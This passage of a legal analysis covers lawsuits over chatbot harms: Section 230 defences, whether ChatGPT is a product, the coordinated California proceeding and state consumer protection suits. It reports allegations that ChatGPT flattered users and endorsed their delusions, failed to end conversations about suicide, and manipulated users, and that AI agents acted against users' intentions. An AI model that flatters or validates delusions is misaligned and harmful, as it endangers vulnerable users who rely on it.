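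OpenAI could reply that the model learned from text that other people wrote, and that users shape its answers with their prompts. That argument might help when ChatGPT repeats a passage from a website. It is much less convincing when ChatGPT allegedly told a man that his mother was spying on him, since nobody else had posted that claim. In another case, *Bouck*, a federal court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that this, too, is an early ruling that other courts need not follow.

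OpenAI nevertheless argued in its answer in Raine, filed on 25 November 2025, that Section 230 bars the family's claims, according to the NBC News report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Defendants often list every available defence in an answer to avoid losing any, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI expects to win on it.

Social media companies had a stronger claim to Section 230 immunity than chatbot makers do, since other people wrote most of the content on their platforms, but they still failed to stop the California cases. In November 2025 the court refused to end three of those cases on this ground and sent them to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). In an order in the first of the three, Kuhl (2026) wrote that Meta "essentially re-litigates questions" she had already decided.

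On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026) that Meta could not immediately appeal a refusal of Section 230 immunity, which makes the defence less useful for delaying a trial. The ruling binds the federal court in San Francisco, so if OpenAI raised the defence there against Soelberg's estate and lost, it would probably have to wait until the end of the case to appeal. State courts have their own rules on appeals.

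### A test: the chatbot that validates a delusion

The Soelberg estate's allegations show how hard it can be to separate design from content. ChatGPT allegedly told Soelberg that he had uncovered a plot to simulate an alien invasion, that he had computer chips in his brain and that his love had given the program a soul.

OpenAI can argue that these delusions are ideas, and that the estate is suing over what the words meant. The estate can answer that the subject hardly mattered, because the model would have agreed with almost any belief Soelberg brought to it. The variety of the delusions supports the estate, since ChatGPT allegedly endorsed beliefs as different as those about aliens, brain chips and a chatbot's soul.

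OpenAI could interrupt a conversation after several hours, or stop memory from carrying a delusion into the next chat, without judging any particular idea. But to make ChatGPT disagree with a man who thinks his mother is spying on him, OpenAI would have to change what the model says, which is much closer to the "ideas or expressions" that Conway excluded. The objection therefore most threatens the delusion cases, which depend heavily on sycophancy. The Raines rely on it less because they also allege missing age checks and a failure to end conversations about suicide.

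On balance, the estate has the better argument. When OpenAI withdrew its overly agreeable update in April 2025, it corrected a general tendency of the model without having to review replies one by one. Unlike a novelist, who chooses each sentence, OpenAI's staff did not choose the sentences Soelberg read. A court could let the estate prove the defect from training and test records and use the chats mainly to show that the defect caused harm. But jurors would still have to read those chats, and they may find it hard to blame the design without also blaming the ideas in them.

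### The Character.AI settlement and the KGM verdict

The parties in Garcia's case announced on 7 January 2026 that they had settled before trial, on largely undisclosed terms, according to Rinkerman. Without the terms, outsiders can't tell how strong the defendants thought the claims were. Because they settled, no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, although lawyers can still cite her opinion.

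SMVLC did get a verdict in a social media case on 25 March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for the depression and anxiety of a 20-year-old woman, K.G.M., who had used their platforms compulsively as a small child. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the jurors awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70 percent. That comes to $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for YouTube.

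K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a test case that can guide thousands of similar suits. SMVLC's Laura Marquez-Garrett was K.G.M.'s counsel of record, according to Fortune (2026), and Rachel Lanier co-led the trial team, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. The two firms also represent Zane Shamblin's parents against OpenAI and bring recent trial experience to a similar argument about design.

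On 9 June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Meta and YouTube did not appeal until July, according to 630 KHOW's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026), so SMVLC's headline announcing the ruling, *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google*, could give the false impression that an appeals court had approved the result.

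The verdict leaves open whether ChatGPT is a product. The jurors answered questions about negligence and failure to warn, and ten of the twelve sided with K.G.M. on every one, Good Morning America reported. They had no reason to consider text that a company's own model had written to a user. The verdict shows that a California jury can punish a company for harmful design without a strict liability claim, so the "service" objection is less of a threat to the OpenAI plaintiffs. But the verdict could still be overturned in the appeal, and OpenAI will also dispute causation in the suicide cases.

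### Rulings in the OpenAI cases

Courthouse News reported in April 2026 that a federal judge had "allowed claims against the maker of ChatGPT to proceed". The judge, Richard Seeborg, ruled that the Adams estate's existing suit in state court did not justify dismissing or pausing the Soelberg estate's case. He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its replies are protected speech or whether Section 230 applies.

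A central question in the San Francisco proceeding on 1 December 2026 was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Neither San Francisco court appears to have ruled on any of the three objections. The motions to dismiss in the Joshi and Gavalas cases may bring earlier answers, but those cases are also in federal trial courts, so the rulings would not bind the state judge in San Francisco.

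## Which cases are heard together, and which run separately?

Judge Ethan Schulman of San Francisco Superior Court is handling Raine, the seven November suits and the Adams estate case together, along with about two dozen newer cases against OpenAI. The Soelberg estate's case runs separately because Emily Lyons filed it in federal court. Edelson PC's suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting and Google's Gemini are also in federal court, and several states have begun suing OpenAI in their own courts.

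### What coordination does

In California, a judge can order lawsuits filed in different counties to be coordinated under one judge if they share an important question of fact or law. Lawyers can then question an OpenAI engineer once for all the cases, and the judge can rule once on a common legal objection, such as the argument that ChatGPT is not a product.

The lawsuits remain separate, though. Each plaintiff still has to prove an injury and its cause, and different juries can try the cases, even in different courts. The twelve lawsuits had not become one, although the title of *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, could give that impression.

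### The petition and Edelson's opposition

SMVLC and TJLP petitioned in November 2025 to coordinate their seven cases with Raine. In the memorandum that accompanies the Superior Court of California's order, they said they expected the eight cases to require testimony from at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, as well as terabytes of electronic records. They argued that without coordination, several judges would have to decide whether the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's replies, and might disagree. They added that mass injury cases rarely settle until one court has gathered them.

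These are the petitioners' own estimates, and The Volokh Conspiracy fairly describes the petition as "a partisan presentation". But the law favored the petitioners. In McGhan, a 1992 case about some 600 breast implant lawsuits, a trial judge refused coordination because the implants, warnings and injuries all differed. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that the lawyers would still prepare for trial more efficiently together. The eight ChatGPT cases had much more in common, since all concerned GPT-4o and alleged harm in or after April 2025.

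OpenAI filed a brief in support. If the cases had run separately, it would have had to defend the same design decisions in several courtrooms, and a loss before one judge would have encouraged plaintiffs elsewhere. OpenAI also had a motion for a pause scheduled for 19 February 2026.

The Raines and First County Bank, both clients of Edelson PC, opposed the petition. Judge Stephen Murphy, who decided it, did not give their reasons or mention a trial date for Raine in his order. They were most likely concerned about delay, because the Raines had a ten-week head start. SMVLC and TJLP argued that the timing was ideal because OpenAI had not answered any of the complaints and nobody had begun discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint eleven days later, so part of that argument was out of date by the hearing on 30 January.

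First County Bank could also have argued that its case was different because it concerns a killing and names Microsoft as a defendant. That argument would have been difficult after McGhan, where the appeals court said the coordinating judge could deal separately with anything unique to one case.

Control may have mattered too. In a coordinated proceeding, a few lawyers do the common work for everyone and often receive a share of what other plaintiffs recover. Edelson PC had only one of the eight cases, so it could expect to lose some say over how Raine proceeded.

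### Murphy's order

Murphy granted the petition at the hearing and signed a written order on 3 February 2026. He recommended San Francisco as the site and designated a single appeals court, the First Appellate District, to review rulings in all the cases. A published decision from that court on whether ChatGPT is a product would generally bind trial judges throughout California.

The order covers twelve cases. Eight were in the petition, and the ninth is the Adams estate case. The other three are DeCruise from San Diego, Jacquez from Alameda County, and Gray from Los Angeles.

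Murphy also stayed, or paused, all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over. The lawyers had to keep trying to resolve any existing disputes over discovery, but they could not file discovery motions or continue to argue over whether the complaints stated valid claims. This made OpenAI's motion for a stay unnecessary. Almost six months later, Schulman was only beginning to plan the litigation, so any worry the Raines had about delay was justified.

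Press reports give different numbers for the cases in this first group. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), which appeared the day before Murphy signed the order, counts 13. The extra case is probably Taylor Rose Knowlton's, which was on a spreadsheet that the petitioners emailed to the court. Murphy left it out because he had no sign that the lawyers had given proper notice, but he said they could raise it with the next judge.

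MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) gives the correct number of cases, twelve, but calls them all wrongful death suits, although Brooks, Madden and Irwin survived.

Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) gives the lowest count. It reported in March that the Judicial Council, which oversees California's courts, had agreed to coordinate "an initial batch" of ten cases. It is unclear which two of Murphy's twelve were missing from that batch. Twelve is the safest figure for February because Murphy named every case.

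### The proceeding under Judge Schulman

The San Francisco proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP No. 5431, has since grown. At a conference on 24 July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told Schulman that the number of lawsuits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Swift also reported that the litigation could last for years.

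I would treat the forecast of 50 with some caution, since a larger group of plaintiffs has more leverage in settlement talks. On 1 December The San Francisco Focal reported 33 coordinated lawsuits, which is substantial growth in four months but still closer to the July figure than to 50. The Lanier Law Firm counted 19 when it announced Rachel Lanier's role in the proceeding. The lawyers in July may have been including lawsuits not yet formally added to it.

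Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, as reported on 4 August in MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The team has four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee. Co-lead counsel usually direct strategy and argue the common motions, while liaison counsel handles communication with the court and the other lawyers. Rachel Lanier, who represents Shamblin's parents, is one of the co-leads.

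The lawyers had jointly proposed this structure, which suggests that the plaintiffs' firms were cooperating better than in January. Schulman evidently had doubts, because he told them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if they didn't.

Schulman does not appear to have set a date for a first trial or chosen any test cases. California's social media litigation is a rough guide to the timing. Judge Kuhl ruled on the main legal objections there in October 2023, and the jury in K.G.M.'s case reached its verdict 29 months later, in March 2026. If Schulman ruled on the equivalent objections in early 2027 and the case then moved at the same pace, the first ChatGPT verdict would come in mid-2029. It could well come sooner, because there are far fewer plaintiffs and most of the important evidence is at one company. An early appeal or a settlement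 would change the timetable.

The choice of the first case would matter a great deal. Raine is the oldest, and Edelson PC has already described Adam Raine's chats in detail. OpenAI might prefer a case about an adult, such as Brooks, because it could rely more on its terms of use and the user's own decisions. Neither case would be a reliable guide to the Adams estate case, because neither jury would have to consider whether OpenAI is responsible for a killing.

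### Why the Soelberg estate is in federal court

California's procedure covers only cases in California state courts. Lyons brought the Soelberg estate's suit in the federal court in San Francisco, so neither Murphy nor Schulman could add it to the state proceeding. Her claims are based on state law, but federal courts can hear such claims when the two sides come from different states and enough money is at stake.

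In March 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the federal case as "parallel" to the Adams estate's suit, according to Law360's timeline of the case, *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. Two weeks later, the estate replied that the suits were distinct.

OpenAI relied on the Colorado River doctrine, which the Supreme Court created in a 1976 dispute over water rights. Under this doctrine, a federal court may defer to a similar case in state court, but only in exceptional circumstances. A federal judge in California will generally refuse to defer if there is substantial doubt that the state case would resolve the federal one.

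Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* describes Judge Richard Seeborg's five-page ruling of April 2026. He accepted that the two estates bring the same legal claims and share some defendants and facts. But he reasoned that whether GPT-4o encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged them in a way that caused her son's suicide. He made a similar point about failure to warn, since OpenAI might have known of one risk and not the other. He also accused OpenAI of "repeatedly" misstating the law.

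Even if a state jury decided that OpenAI could not have foreseen any danger to Suzanne Adams, her son's estate could still argue that the company should have foreseen that a delusional user might kill himself. If Seeborg had paused the federal case, the estate might have waited years for a verdict that did not resolve its main question.

Seeborg's decision is sound, but it leaves two courts to interpret the same conversations. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) notes that the federal case will proceed alongside the state litigation. One judge could find that ChatGPT is a product and the other that it is a service. SMVLC and TJLP wanted to avoid this kind of inconsistency, but coordination within California cannot prevent it. A decision by a California appeals court would help, since federal judges usually follow such decisions when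 they apply California law.

### Newer suits over a user's own mental health

Most of the coordinated cases concern harm to the person who was using ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more of them in San Francisco on 14 October 2026. They had already brought a dozen cases against OpenAI in California's state courts.

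SMVLC is co-counsel in one of the October suits, for Charbel Habib, a Lebanese civil engineer whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in April 2026. Habib alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and, over several months, led his son to believe that life was suffering. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, he says the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. According to the complaint, ChatGPT did not end the conversation when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself.

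Habib says that his son Mathias had no history of mental illness. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI will find it harder to blame an existing condition, as it does in Raine. But Mathias died nearly two years after the launch of GPT-4o, and if he was using a later model by then, the evidence that GPT-4o was rushed to launch would help his father much less. His use of a later model would also weaken one of the original arguments for coordination, that every case involved the same version of the product.

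Two of the other October plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused their psychosis. Tech Justice Law represents them with McKool Smith, a trial firm, and says both are recovering. The fourth plaintiff is James Gates. Tech Justice Law expects the new cases to join the San Francisco proceeding, and the Habib case had joined it by December.

The Gemini suit also concerns the death of a user, Joel Gavalas's son Jonathan, but Google is the defendant and the case is in federal court, so it runs separately from the ChatGPT proceeding. A ruling on whether a chatbot is a product could still influence both.

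### Suits over violence to other people

The families and survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting brought the largest group of claims over violence. Edelson PC filed seven suits for them in San Francisco's federal court in April 2026 and 30 more on 2 September. The September plaintiffs, who include students, teachers and a principal, were at the school during the shooting, according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*.

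The September complaints add an allegation that OpenAI's global affairs team rejected the safety team's alleged advice to call the police. Chris Lehane leads the global affairs team, which handles public relations. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved.

The plaintiffs may not have strong evidence for this yet. In at least one complaint they allege it "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they believe but cannot state from direct knowledge. They will need internal messages or testimony to prove it. Even if they are wrong about Lehane, the company has acknowledged that it did not alert the police when it flagged the account eight months before the shooting, and Altman has apologised.

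Edelson PC filed the Gemini suit and the first Tumbler Ridge suits in federal court within three months of losing the argument over coordination. This keeps the suits out of Schulman's proceeding and outside its leadership team's control. The firm may have had other reasons for choosing federal court, such as having clients who live in Canada or Florida.

A raw count of lawsuits can mislead. Before September, Bond counted more than 30 suits in state and federal courts over harm involving users of any company's chatbot. Edelson PC filed almost as many more in one day, all over a single shooting that was already the subject of seven suits.

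A case's subject does not determine which court hears it. The Adams estate case concerns violence against another person, but it is part of the San Francisco proceeding because First County Bank sued in state court.

| Subject | Cases | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the user | Raine, the November suits, Habib | San Francisco proceeding |
| Harm to the user | Soelberg estate; Gavalas v. Google | Federal courts, California |
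| Violence to others | Adams estate | San Francisco proceeding |
| Violence to others | Tumbler Ridge (37 suits) | Federal court, San Francisco |
| Violence to others | Joshi, over the Florida State University shooting | Federal court, Florida |
| Consumer protection | Florida and eight other states | Each state's own courts |

### State consumer protection cases

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state accused the company and Altman of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children, and failing to warn users of its dangers. Florida's attorney general is also criminally investigating OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting.

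Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints, and the states share the same outside lawyers. But each attorney general filed separately, so nine state courts are now set to consider many of the same claims. A procedure like California's cannot bring these cases before one state judge because it only covers cases within a single state.

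The eight suits mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The attorneys general cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion, as the Raines do. They also go well beyond the private cases, objecting to bad tax advice, the collection of children's data and AI agents that act against their users' intentions. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested such agents.

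Causation is usually less of an obstacle for a state than for a bereaved family. In a typical consumer protection case, the state has to show that a company's statements were likely to mislead people, but it doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death. However, the money a state wins is often paid as penalties or spent on public programmes, so the Raines could not rely on Florida's case to compensate them.

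California's attorney general has also sued OpenAI. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported on 17 November that the state accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety and developing models that could endanger the public. A public nuisance is something that interferes with the health or safety of a whole community, and a court can order whoever is responsible to stop it. The suit could overlap with Raine, in which the parents want a court to impose age checks and parental consent. If California or another state won similar restrictions first, the Raines would have less need for a court order, but their claim for damages would remain.
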